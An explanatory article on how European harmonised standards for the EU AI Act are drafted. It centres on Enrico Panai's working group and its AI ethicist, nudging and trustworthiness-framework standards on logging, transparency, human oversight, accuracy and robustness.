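# Enrico Panai and the drafting of harmonised standards for the EU AI Act

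## How standards for the AI Act are made

Enrico Panai, an AI ethicist, chairs one of the five working groups that write European standards to support the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act). His group, Working Group 4 (WG4), drafts texts on five of the ten subjects for which the European Commission has requested standards. Companies that follow the finished standards can presume that they comply with the law, so a chair who steers the experts towards an agreed wording influences what the law requires in practice.

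### Why the law leaves the detail to standards

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its strictest product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those in uses or products, such as hiring or medical devices, where a failure could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Articles 9 to 15 state these requirements in general terms. For example, the provider of a system (roughly, the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but Article 15 does not specify a figure or a test.

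Since 1985, the EU has written much of its product law under what it called the New Approach. Legislation states only "essential requirements" and European standards supply the technical detail, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. There are also practical reasons to leave the technical detail of AI law to standards. No single accuracy threshold would suit both a program that sorts job applications and one that reads X-rays, and new techniques reach products faster than legislators can amend a regulation.

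Even the standards will stay fairly general in places. In October 2024 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, published a brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, which warned that standards might not be able to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It proposed that they tell providers how to choose a metric, how to measure it reliably and what evidence to keep. The Centre thought a standard could be more concrete on logging and list a minimum set of things to record, such as timestamps, software versions and user actions.

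A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards organisation writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law, and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. A provider whose system follows such a standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must treat the system as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers unless it is shown not to. In its public answers to common questions, the Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to the authorities.

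Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that meets the law by other means has to make and defend its own case that its methods suffice. Providers of some biometric systems have a further incentive to use the standards. Under Article 43 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, they may assess their own compliance only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise, an outside assessment body must do it.

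### The Commission's order

The process starts with a standardisation request, in which the Commission formally asks for standards to be written. The Commission issued the first one for AI, M/593, on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. It addressed the request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of European countries, such as AFNOR in France. They could have refused the request, but they accepted it.

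The second request, M/613, followed on 23 June 2025. People usually call it an amendment, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) formally repeals and replaces M/593. The Commission said it made the change because the request had to match the final text of the Act and because CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays in September 2024. The ten subjects stayed the same.

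| Subject | AI Act provision | What the standards have to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Article 9 | A continuous process for finding and reducing risks to people throughout the system's life |
| Datasets | Article 10 | Data governance and data quality, including unwanted bias |
| Record keeping | Article 12 | What a system logs, and how |
| Transparency | Article 13 | The information that providers give to deployers, the organisations using the system |
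| Human oversight | Article 14 | How providers select and test measures that let people control the system |
| Accuracy | Article 15 | How providers select, measure and declare accuracy metrics |
| Robustness | Article 15 | Resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies |
| Cybersecurity | Article 15 | Security measures in proportion to the system's risks |
| Quality management | Article 17 | The provider's internal procedures, including monitoring after sale |
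| Conformity assessment | Article 43 | How the provider or an outside body checks compliance |

Technical documentation, the subject of Article 11, has no standard of its own. M/613 requires CEN and CENELEC to cover it in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management.

The delivery date for the standards is unclear. M/593 had set April 2025. The text of M/613 gives 31 August 2025, but *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from the drafting committee's secretariat that the Council of the European Union circulated in September 2025, gives August 2026. The later date makes more sense because M/613 allows two months just to update the work programme. If the printed date were right, that update would have been due at about the same time as the standards themselves. The decision also does not expire until 28 February 2027.

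SC 42, the AI committee of the international bodies ISO and IEC, has published many standards, and CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards in full. M/613 permits this only where the international text is compatible with the Act's purpose and definitions. The Commission examined the best-known candidate, ISO/IEC 42001:2023 on AI management systems, and rejected it for Article 17 because of its concept of risk. International AI standards tend to deal with risks to the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the AI Act is about risks to the people whom the AI affects. An organisation could manage the risks to its objectives well and still leave a job applicant exposed to discrimination.

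### The committee and its working groups

CEN and CENELEC set up their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021. Representatives of organisations in more than 20 countries take part, and the Danish standards body runs the secretariat. Five working groups divide the work:

- WG1 advises on strategy and hosts the task groups on technical coherence and on inclusiveness.
- WG2, on operational aspects, drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.
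- WG3, on engineering aspects, deals with datasets, bias and particular technologies such as computer vision.
- WG4, on foundational and societal aspects, is Panai's group and drafts the AI trustworthiness framework, the prEN 18229 series.
- WG5 handles cybersecurity.

Experts draft the standards in working groups. They normally join by applying to their country's standards body, which appoints them. Within a working group, they seek consensus rather than voting as countries. The group's chair, called the convenor, runs the discussion and judges when a text has enough support to move on. Only the national standards bodies vote. Each has a committee that follows JTC 21's work and decides the country's position, so an expert who loses an argument in the working group can raise it again in that committee.

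Several organisations take part without a vote. EU law gives a special role to four of them, which represent interests often missing from standards work: Small Business Standards for smaller firms, ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment and the European Trade Union Confederation for workers. They can send experts, comment on drafts and lead groups. Small Business Standards convenes WG2, and the trade union confederation leads the inclusiveness task group.

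The Commission has no vote either. It told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials were registered in JTC 21 as observers and counsellors, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They attend meetings, explain the law and point out problems, but they do not draft the standards.

### From working draft to published standard

A draft begins as a project with a title and a scope, approved by the national standards bodies in JTC 21. Approval can take a long time. The Joint Research Centre reported in 2024 that agreeing on new projects and their scope had often been difficult and had tested the committee's decision-making.

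The working group then writes a working draft, circulates it among its experts, collects comments and rewrites it, usually several times. A formal decision ends this stage only once the convenor and the group consider the text mature. The Commission's observers can raise objections throughout. In February 2025 the Commission also had about a dozen officials review every draft harmonised standard for the Act. They found problems with the drafts' structure, scope and level of technical detail, and with how the standards fitted together. Later that year the governing Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC changed who writes some of the drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small drafting group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed ones.

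The national standards bodies in the committee then vote on whether the draft is ready to leave JTC 21. If they decide it isn't, it returns to the working group. A draft that passes becomes a prEN, the prefix for a draft European standard, and goes to Public Enquiry, which usually lasts twelve weeks. Each national body publishes the draft for comment nationally, and anyone may respond, including people who have never attended a meeting. The body then submits its comments and a vote, which carries more weight for larger countries.

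If the enquiry vote fails, JTC 21 has to rework the draft and may hold a second enquiry. If it succeeds, the working group still has to accept, adapt or reject each comment, which can take months on a contested text. The convenor matters here too, since comments from two countries may contradict each other and someone has to find wording that both will vote for. Changing the substance too much can also force a new enquiry.

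National standards bodies then approve or reject the revised text in a Formal Vote, when only editorial corrections are still possible. If they reject it, it returns to the committee. A committee may also skip this vote after a successful enquiry, which saves time but removes the countries' last chance to refuse the revised wording. CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard with the prefix EN, and their members must adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it.

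### Annex Z and the Commission's assessment

Publication completes the work of CEN and CENELEC, but it does not give the standard any special legal effect. A company can buy the standard and follow it, and may well find it useful as evidence of compliance with the Act, but no authority has to presume compliance until the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission argued that a harmonised standard is not part of EU law before citation, and that the case law obliging it to disclose such standards does not apply to drafts.

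The Commission's decision to cite a standard depends on its harmonised standards (HAS) assessment. In many fields, outside consultants do much of this checking. For the AI Act, the Commission decided to use its own staff from the AI Office, with support from the Joint Research Centre, and they work from the consultants' checklist. They check, among other things, that the requirements are clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, that other people could reproduce the tests, that the standard concerns the product itself and not merely the company's competence or resources, and that the drafters have not reinterpreted the law.

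Much of the assessment depends on Annex Z, a table at the back of a harmonised standard that links its clauses to provisions of the law. A row might pair a clause on testing oversight measures with the part of Article 14 that it supports. If no clause corresponds to a legal requirement, following the standard gives a company no presumption of conformity with that requirement. M/613 therefore obliges the drafters to state in Annex Z which relevant requirements the standard leaves out or covers only in part. If a definition differs from the one in the Act, they must note the difference in the annex, and the Act's definition prevails.

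M/613 also prohibits a clause from claiming to cover a legal requirement if the clause only refers the reader to another standard that addresses it. This matters for JTC 21 because its standards are closely connected, and drafters have to decide which one will address each point in substance. According to StandICT.eu's *prCEN/CLC/TR 18347 Overview and architecture of standards*, JTC 21's guide to how the standards fit together will contain neither requirements nor guidance and will give no presumption of conformity.

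If a standard fails the assessment, the Commission can decline to cite it, and CEN and CENELEC then have to revise it. Article 41 of the Act also allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate. Under a recital in the copy of the Act on Springlex (2024), it should first consider whether technical complexity explains the delay. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use this power and spoke of issuing guidance to fill the gaps.

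The Commission cites a standard by publishing an implementing decision in the Official Journal. A member state or the European Parliament can still object formally that the standard does not fully satisfy the requirements it is meant to cover, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

Critics have doubted that the Commission has much control over the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that private bodies were making rules behind closed doors and that these rules had legal force. In the decision of 25 November 2026, in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies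 for more openness.

By then one standard had completed the whole process. EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, comes from WG2, not from Panai's group. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and CEN-CENELEC announced its publication at the end of that month in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It acquired its legal effect only on 14 October 2026, about three months after its adoption, after the Commission had cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

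As of early December 2026, EN 18286 appears to be the only AI Act standard that the Commission has cited. It supports Article 17, which concerns how a provider organises its work. Providers seem to have no cited standard yet for the requirements on the systems themselves in Articles 9 to 15, which include the five subjects that WG4 handles.

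## Panai's posts and the ethics standards of his working group

Panai came to standards work from philosophy and consultancy. According to *Enrico Panai*, a speaker profile from the February 2024 programme of WAICF, an AI festival in Cannes, he studied the philosophy of information, worked as a consultant in Italy and taught digital humanities for six years as an adjunct professor at the University of Sassari. He moved to France in 2007 and has consulted there for large companies. In 2017 he studied cybersecurity awareness at a state institute in Paris.

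Panai's main post in standardisation is as convenor of WG4. *European AI standardization and the AI Act*, by Hilding and Fischer (2024), two consultants at the Danish standards body, still showed Laurence Devillers of France in the role on 2 May 2024. Panai took over some time after that, but the exact date does not seem to be public.

He is also the project editor of an international standard on AI-enhanced nudging, which WG4 shares with SC 42. JTC 21 listed him as editor of the European version in August 2024, and Filip (2024), in *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*, recorded in October 2024 that SC 42's working group on trustworthiness had confirmed Panai as editor of the international version. *Enrico Panai*, his page on the website of StandICT.eu, a programme that funds European standards experts, also mentions the ethics committee on AI at AFNOR, the French standards body, but does not give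 a date or title for his work there.

### What a convenor does and does not do

Panai steers WG4 towards consensus, which gives him some influence over wording and timing, but he cannot adopt a standard or start a project on his own. When a WG4 convenor, probably still Devillers at the time, suggested developing the nudging standard jointly with SC 42, JTC 21's advisory group had to agree, and the project needed a new proposal, which SC 42's members then voted on.

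The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC can also overrule a working group's priorities. On 30 September 2025 they postponed the registration of any new project without a direct link to the Commission's request. The pause lasts until the requested standards have been through Public Enquiry and the working group responsible has dealt with the comments, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explained in its November issue. (ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation, which publishes the newsletter for JTC 21's inclusiveness task group.)

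Convening a group is a separate job from editing a draft. Each project has an editor, who keeps the text and proposes an answer to every comment on it. ETUC's February 2026 newsletter describes this process for the standard on AI ethicists. The editor published proposed answers on 13 January. Experts could send further contributions until 5 February and ask the group to reconsider particular answers until 10 February, and the group discussed everything on 12 February. The editor therefore has the first say on most of the wording, but the group can change it.

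Other experts contribute passages and comments without holding any office. A convenor may also do this and may edit a project, as Panai does for the one on nudging. But JTC 21's internal dashboard, which ETUC's newsletter of September 2024 reproduced in full, lists him as editor of only that project. Alessio Tartaro edited the standard on AI ethicists, and Piercosma Bisconti edited the AI trustworthiness framework. Editors may have changed since. Because drafts in progress are confidential, outsiders usually can't tell which expert wrote a given passage, and it would be a mistake to credit Panai with everything WG4 produces.

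### The StandICT fellowships

StandICT.eu gives financial support to European experts who work in standards bodies. StandICT.eu lists six proposals by Panai:

- "Journey Towards Ethical AI", on nudging, competence and an ethics roadmap
- "Navigating AI Ethics", on nudges, competences, trust and the roadmap
- "The EU Path to AI", on trustworthiness, ethics, sustainability and fundamental rights
- "advancing the development of standards within the assigned technical area"
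- a second "The EU Path to AI", on the same four subjects
- "AI Trustworthiness Framework for the EU AI ACT", which also takes in WG4's other subjects

All six awards are for developing new standards. In the last one, Panai states that the fellowship supports his convenorship and his work in WG4, so at least some of the money pays for chairing the group rather than drafting. The page does not give their amounts or dates.

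The proposals seem to be in chronological order, since the fifth describes an AI trustworthiness framework with two parts and the sixth describes one with five, which matches how the project developed. If they are, Panai's funded work began with nudging and the competences of ethicists, and the framework became its main subject later. The two longest entries cover nearly all of WG4's projects, including several that other people edited, so they are better read as a description of the group's programme than as a list of his own texts.

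### The group's other projects

Besides the trustworthiness framework, WG4 has eight projects on ethics, rights, the environment and infrastructure. The editors listed in the table come from JTC 21's August 2024 dashboard, and most of the statuses come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization*, a Luxembourg data sheet from July 2026.

| Project | Type of document | Editor in August 2024 | Latest status |
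|---|---|---|---|
| Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists (EN 18274) | European standard | Alessio Tartaro | Published in 2026 |
| AI-enhanced nudging (ISO/IEC 25029) | International standard, in parallel as a European one | Enrico Panai | Draft in enquiry in summer 2026 |
| Environmentally sustainable AI (CEN/CLC/TR 18145) | Technical report | Valeria Livina | Published in 2025 |
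| Environmental impact evaluation (prEN 18287) | European standard | Juliette Fropier | In development |
| Impact assessment and EU fundamental rights | Technical report | Natalia Giorgi | In development |
| Tools for handling ethical issues | Technical specification | Pablo Penarubia | In development |
| Upskilling organisations on AI ethics | Technical specification | Pablo Penarubia | In development |
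| Risk management in critical digital infrastructure | Technical report | Not yet on the list | In development |

A technical report only provides information, while a technical specification can set requirements. Unlike a full European standard, neither obliges countries to withdraw conflicting national standards.

None of the eight documents appears to answer the Commission's request, and a company that followed them all would gain no legal advantage under the AI Act. The dashboard listed the first seven as beyond the scope of supporting the request, with the remark "currently lower priority". The eighth, on critical infrastructure, was added to the programme later. It touches on risk management, one of the ten subjects in the request, but it is a technical report of guidance, which cannot give a presumption of conformity.

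WG4 is also responsible for a few texts from SC 42 that do support the request indirectly. Two of them, EN ISO/IEC 22989 on AI terminology and EN ISO/IEC 23053 on describing machine-learning systems, became European standards in 2023, and SC 42 has been amending both to cover generative AI. Another, ISO/IEC 12792, classifies the information that different people may need about an AI system.

### EN 18274: what an AI ethicist should be able to do

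Organisations that want advice on AI ethics have had no agreed way to tell who is qualified to give it. In a second profile, StandICT.eu's *Enrico Panai*, Panai writes that ethicists lack standardised competences, "causing hesitation among organisations to embrace AI ethics". He gives no figures there for how common this hesitation is. In his latest fellowship proposal, he adds that EN 18274 would support training and qualifications that people could take from one EU country to another. Panai works in the profession, so he has direct knowledge of it and a professional interest in its recognition.

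Tartaro, the editor, gave a similar justification in *AI ethics in European standardisation* (2024), where he argued that a defined set of competences would reduce risks and give businesses more confidence in ethicists. He added that the standard would not cover what is ethically good or bad, prescribe what a business ought to do, or introduce new ethical principles.

The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), keeps to that limit. It defines an AI ethicist as a professional competent in "studying, analysing and providing guidance" on the ethics of AI. Ethicists are primarily advisers, and the organisation's leaders and the relevant stakeholders remain responsible for the final decision. Moral deliberation must take place in an internal committee and must never be left to one ethicist or even a group of them. A contract must secure the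 ethicist's independence. Ethicists must keep the company's information confidential, but should also set up mechanisms to protect whistle-blowers.

The draft sets out eleven competences. Five concern governance:

- awareness, education and training
- stakeholder management
- distinguishing ethical from legal concerns
- communication
- resource management

The other six concern the life cycle of an AI system, from design to retirement:

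- implementing AI ethics
- assessing ethical and societal impact
- ethics-based auditing
- documentation and process quality
- ethical reasoning
- ethical mediation

For each competence, the draft describes the intended outcome and the knowledge and skills required. For stakeholder management, for instance, the ethicist must know how to identify the people with an interest in a system and know the associations that represent consumers, workers or children. The ethicist must also be able to negotiate and resolve conflicts. With a hiring tool, that might mean getting recruiters and a trade union to agree on when a person must review a rejection.

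Ethicists must show their knowledge through qualifications and experience, and their skills through the ability to carry out the relevant tasks. The draft is meant to serve as a basis for a certification scheme, but it sets no levels of proficiency for the individual competences. Whoever sets up such a scheme will have to decide how much knowledge of auditing, for example, is enough, and two certifiers could reach quite different answers. Employers also keep full discretion over what their ethicists do, which may make the ethicists' contractual independence less effective, since an ethicist who only trains staff has little chance to question a product.

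The Public Enquiry ran from 18 September to 11 December 2025. The closing date of 11 December 2026 in ETUC's December 2025 newsletter is a misprint, since WG4 was already working through the comments in January 2026. The national standards bodies approved the draft with comments. A final draft followed in April 2026, according to the German standards body DIN's catalogue entry, *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026). The standard had been published by July 2026.

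The Estonian edition has been in force since 17 August 2026. Its catalogue entry, EVS's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026), does not link the standard to any EU directive or regulation. CEN-CENELEC likewise counts EN 18286, not EN 18274, as the first standard in support of the AI Act. The edition's scope is almost word for word that of the enquiry draft, but the detailed requirements may have changed after the comments.

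### ISO/IEC 25029: nudging with AI

A nudge is a way of presenting choices that steers people towards one of them without removing the others. A pre-ticked box for weekly delivery in a shopping app is a digital nudge, because customers can untick it but many won't. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging* defines AI-enhanced nudging mechanisms as digital nudges that AI systems enhance.

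If the shopping app instead learns from each customer's behaviour, it might offer the weekly delivery to one customer late in the evening, when she tends to accept offers, and tell another that his neighbours have already signed up. Nobody at the company chose that message for that person, so it is harder to decide who is responsible if the nudge exploits a weakness. The AI Standards Hub draws the same contrast in its entry on the project, saying that people design the mechanism of an ordinary digital nudge and build it into a deterministic system, so moral responsibility is direct.

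The project began in JTC 21, where WG4's draft was already quite mature before the joint work with SC 42 started. Filip, who convenes the SC 42 group, reported difficult ballot comments, a manual transfer of the text between two drafting systems, and wrong information from JTC 21 about who the editor was. An acting editor led the first international meetings, where the experts agreed on major changes to the draft. The group asked to extend the schedule from 18 months to 36.

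SC 42 narrowed the scope at the same time. The original version included processes for companies to assess themselves and for outside auditors to check them. The group deleted these because a standard should stay neutral about who assesses compliance. It kept the definitions, a methodology, indicators and requirements for designing responsible nudges.

In February 2026 the experts expected to finish with the comments on the committee draft by early March. A draft international standard followed. The latest stage on public record is the German enquiry on that draft, which ran from 3 July to 3 September 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

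EVS's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) does not link the nudging draft to any EU law. The AI Act prohibits some harmful manipulation by AI, but the Commission's request covers high-risk systems, not the prohibitions. A company that followed the standard would still have to check separately that its nudges were legal.

### Rights, ethics guidance, the environment and infrastructure

Under Article 27 of the AI Act, some organisations must assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they use it. WG4 began a project on these assessments in spring 2024. According to ETUC's newsletter of May 2024, the project would explore which technical and organisational measures protect people, to help develop standards for fundamental rights but "not to standardise fundamental rights" themselves. In August 2024 the committee had not decided whether to produce a technical report or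 a full standard. It has since chosen the report, which commits it to less than a standard would. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law was quicker, publishing a guide to these assessments with the Danish Institute for Human Rights in December 2025, ETUC reported.

The two projects on ethics guidance also started in spring 2024. One covers tools for handling ethical issues over the life of an AI system, and the other covers teaching an organisation's staff about AI ethics and social concerns. Panai argues in his fellowship proposals that smaller companies need this help most, because they have to choose tools, train developers and find a competent ethicist. Both projects were still in development in July 2026.

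WG4's environmental work is further along. The 2025 technical report provides a framework for measuring AI's environmental impact. According to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 4*, it covers emissions over a system's whole life and emissions that AI helps to avoid, for example by managing energy use better. Avoided emissions are harder to establish because they depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the AI.

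The follow-up, prEN 18287, started as a technical specification with guidelines and metrics. In autumn 2025 the national standards bodies approved it as a project for a full European standard, and its current title refers to "requirements and guidance" for evaluating environmental impact. It could therefore have more force than the report, although it is also outside the Commission's request.

The newest project is a technical report on applying risk management in critical digital infrastructure. Panai says it complements WG2's general standard on AI risk management by providing methods, use cases and a classification of hazards for systems whose failure would have wide effects. It was still in development in July 2026.

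## The AI trustworthiness framework

WG4's main contribution to the Commission's request is the AI trustworthiness framework, a series of draft standards numbered prEN 18229. It now has five parts, on logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. By early December 2026, two parts had gone to Public Enquiry, and none seems to have been published.

### From one framework to five parts

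The series began as a single document. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German catalogue entry for what is now the logging part, dates the project to 9 April 2024 and still shows the original scope, which was "high-level horizontal requirements" (general requirements for every sector) and a method for adapting them to particular uses. StandICT.eu's *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard* described the document as an "entry point" to more detailed standards on seven subjects, including data quality and cybersecurity, which other working groups handle.

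The comment period on an early version closed on 12 November 2024, according to the Serbian standards body, ISS. In February 2025 JTC 21 sent the framework to the Commission as one of six provisional drafts, according to the April issue of ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). On 15 May DIN opened a second project, for a part on accuracy and robustness. Logging, transparency and human oversight stayed together in Part 1.

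Both parts kept the old general wording until new scopes were approved in autumn 2025. ETUC printed the new scopes in November. Each part would now provide "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" on its own subjects, and the scopes no longer included the word "high-level" or the method for adapting the requirements. The change made the texts more useful as harmonised standards. A clause that only points to another standard can't cover a legal requirement, so an "entry point" with the detail elsewhere would probably have given companies little presumption of conformity.

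In December 2025 ETUC reported that Part 1 should go to enquiry on 23 January 2026 and Part 2 on 11 February. The working group nearly kept to that timetable. On 7 and 9 January it went through the last requests to reconsider the editor's answers for Part 1, and on 28 and 30 January it did the same for Part 2. But the Commission had announced in November that it would assess every requested standard before the enquiry, so the texts had to go to it first. By the time of ETUC's February newsletter, Part 1 had been sent to the Commission and Part 2 was about to follow.

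The structure then changed again. On 11 March 2026 the Serbian catalogue recorded a new Part 3, on transparency and human oversight, in ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*. This suggests that Part 1 had shrunk to logging and that the series had three parts for a while. On 29 May DIN began a separate project on human oversight alone. Part 2 changed subject. Its DIN entry has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but a scope about transparency. Accuracy and robustness became Parts 4 and 5, which DIN registered on 4 August. A July data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still lists only the first three parts.

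| Part | AI Act provision | Enquiry date planned in December 2025 | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Logging | Article 12 | 23 January 2026 | Enquiry opened on 28 May 2026 |
| 2: Transparency | Article 13 | 23 January 2026 | Still a draft in November 2026; German draft edition planned for January 2027 |
| 3: Human oversight | Article 14 | 23 January 2026 | Enquiry draft out since 30 July 2026; German comment period closed on 7 October |
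| 4: Accuracy | Article 15 | 11 February 2026 | Registered in Germany on 4 August 2026; no draft listed |
| 5: Robustness | Article 15 | 11 February 2026 | Registered in Germany on 4 August 2026; no draft listed |

Logging was about four months late against the December plan, and human oversight about six. Transparency will be about a year late if the German date holds. The delay is longer against the original schedule. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the catalogue entry and preview for the logging part, gives 12 February 2025 as the due date for the enquiry and 30 May 2027 as the publication date. CEN-CENELEC had wanted the standards by the end of 2026. The results of the enquiries on logging and human oversight do not seem to be public.

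Neither JTC 21 nor the Commission appears to have published a reason for the split into five. The timing suggests that the Commission's review prompted it, since Part 1 went to the Commission in January or early February and the first sign of a new structure dates from March. But nothing on the public record confirms that the Commission asked for it. The split also meant that the logging text could go to enquiry while the experts were still working on transparency. Panai's justification is that separate parts are cheaper for small companies.

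The renumbering has made some official guidance out of date. The Spanish AI supervisory agency (AESIA) refers readers to prEN 18229-1 in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) and to prEN 18229-2 in its *Robustness guideline*. Those numbers now belong to the parts on logging and transparency, so looking for a part by its title is safer.

### Logging

Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people in a crowd by their faces, so providers of other high-risk systems have to work out what to log.

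The enquiry draft starts by defining an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that fails to happen. A sensor's failure to send an expected reading is therefore an event. Other examples in the draft are a fall in prediction accuracy and changes in security status or data quality.

The draft also explains how much logging is enough. A provider does not have to keep everything, but the logs must allow "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" for an authority or the provider to check that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

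How much traceability a system needs depends on the hazardous situations the provider has identified. The draft has a table of questions about these situations, each linked to additional requirements. For example, if the harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For systems whose effects take years to appear, this is stricter than a fixed retention period.

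Further clauses link groups of events to each purpose in Article 12 and cover storage, protection of the logs and privacy. The provider must also keep reassessing which events to log. DIN's contents list for the draft includes a summary table of events, but the provider decides exactly what to record, based on the purposes of logging. That makes sense in a standard for all sectors, but two providers of similar products could log different things, which may be a problem in the Commission's assessment.

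### How the logging part relates to ISO/IEC 24970

SC 42 has been developing a standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, in parallel with the European work. It describes common logging capabilities and requirements, and an information model for structuring the records. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes a division of labour in which the international standard supplies the technical specification, and the European one fits it into the regulation and provides Annex Z. The arrangement follows the Vienna Agreement of 1991, under which ISO and CEN avoid developing the same standard twice.

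The logging draft, Part 1, lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, so some or all of that standard's content becomes part of the European requirements. A provider following Part 1 will therefore need both documents. Besides Annex Z, Part 1 adds its own rules on traceability and retention.

ISO/IEC 24970 may also get legal effect of its own. In February 2026 ETUC wrote that it should support Article 12 "at least in part", provided the Commission's assessment was positive. The international standard had reached its final draft by early June, but the Luxembourg data sheet still listed it as under development in July. Part 1 also has normative references to WG2's standards on quality management, which is finished, and risk management, which was still in development in July. Providers can hardly apply the logging part in full until everything it depends on is ready.

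### Transparency

Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must come with instructions for use. VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German electrotechnical association, sums up what these must contain:

- the provider's identity and contact details
- the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations
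- any changes the provider has planned in advance
- the measures for human oversight
- the hardware and maintenance the system needs
- how its logging works

The article recommends prEN 18229-2 for practical implementation but does not mention any of its specific requirements. The draft's published scope, on StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, is a single sentence that follows the same formula as those of the other parts. So the public record does not show what the draft adds to Article 13.

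A standard would be most useful where Article 13 is vague. For example, the instructions have to be clear and complete, but the Act does not specify how a provider can check that a deployer has understood them. ISO/IEC 12792, the international classification of information about AI systems published in 2025, could help with deciding what to include, although it is not clear whether Part 2 uses it. Article 13 concerns deployers, while other provisions of EU law address explaining a system to the people it affects.

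### Human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The provider may build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

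The draft's contents list, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), divides oversight measures into three categories: reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. Providers have to consider how quickly a person would need to react, which presumably helps them choose between the categories. Reviewing outputs afterwards may be enough for a decision that an organisation can easily undo, but it would be too late to stop a machine from injuring someone.

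Several headings concern problems that Article 14 does not mention. One covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, such as when a system acts within milliseconds. Another covers overload and conflict, and a third limits the residual risk connected with measures the deployer implements. The third could matter a great deal in practice, because a provider might otherwise tell its customers to "monitor the system carefully" and leave the difficult part to them.

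The draft has a clause on testing for automation bias, whereas the Act refers only to enabling people to remain aware of it. For example, a provider might insert wrong recommendations and count how many of them the reviewers notice. Separate clauses cover disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and bringing the system to a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it. The draft's contents list includes clauses on technical measures to block unreviewed matches and on the reviewers' independence and competence, but it doesn't show how demanding those clauses are.

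The British version of the draft came out on 30 July 2026 (BSI, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). According to DIN, the German version followed on 7 August, with a two-month comment period.

### Accuracy and robustness

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. They can make a system more robust with backups, for example. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider must address feedback loops, in which biased outputs become data for later learning.

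Very little is public about what the drafts will add. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page gives the scope of Part 4 as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for accuracy in any sector. DIN's entry for Part 5 has only a title and dates. The experts can draw on a joint text on both subjects that they had finished by early February 2026, but how much of it they will keep is unknown.

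Accuracy and robustness need different tests, which may be one reason to separate them. A provider can measure accuracy by comparing a system's outputs with correct answers under normal conditions. To test robustness, it has to decide what should stay stable and under which disturbances. A program that reads X-rays might be very accurate on images from one hospital's scanner but fail on those from another.

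More specialised standards will provide some of the detailed tests. WG3 is working on evaluation methods for computer vision and language processing, and SC 42 has a draft on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Parts 4 and 5 can therefore stay fairly general, but a provider may need to consult several documents to choose one test.

### Can a provider use only some of the parts?

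Panai argues for the five-part structure in his latest fellowship proposal on StandICT.eu. He describes the parts as "independently citable standards" and says a company with a narrow AI application can show conformity with "the one or two relevant parts". He writes that a single large standard would make the company deal with requirements that do not apply to its product. He expects the cost of compliance to fall in proportion to the product's risk, which would help smaller firms most.

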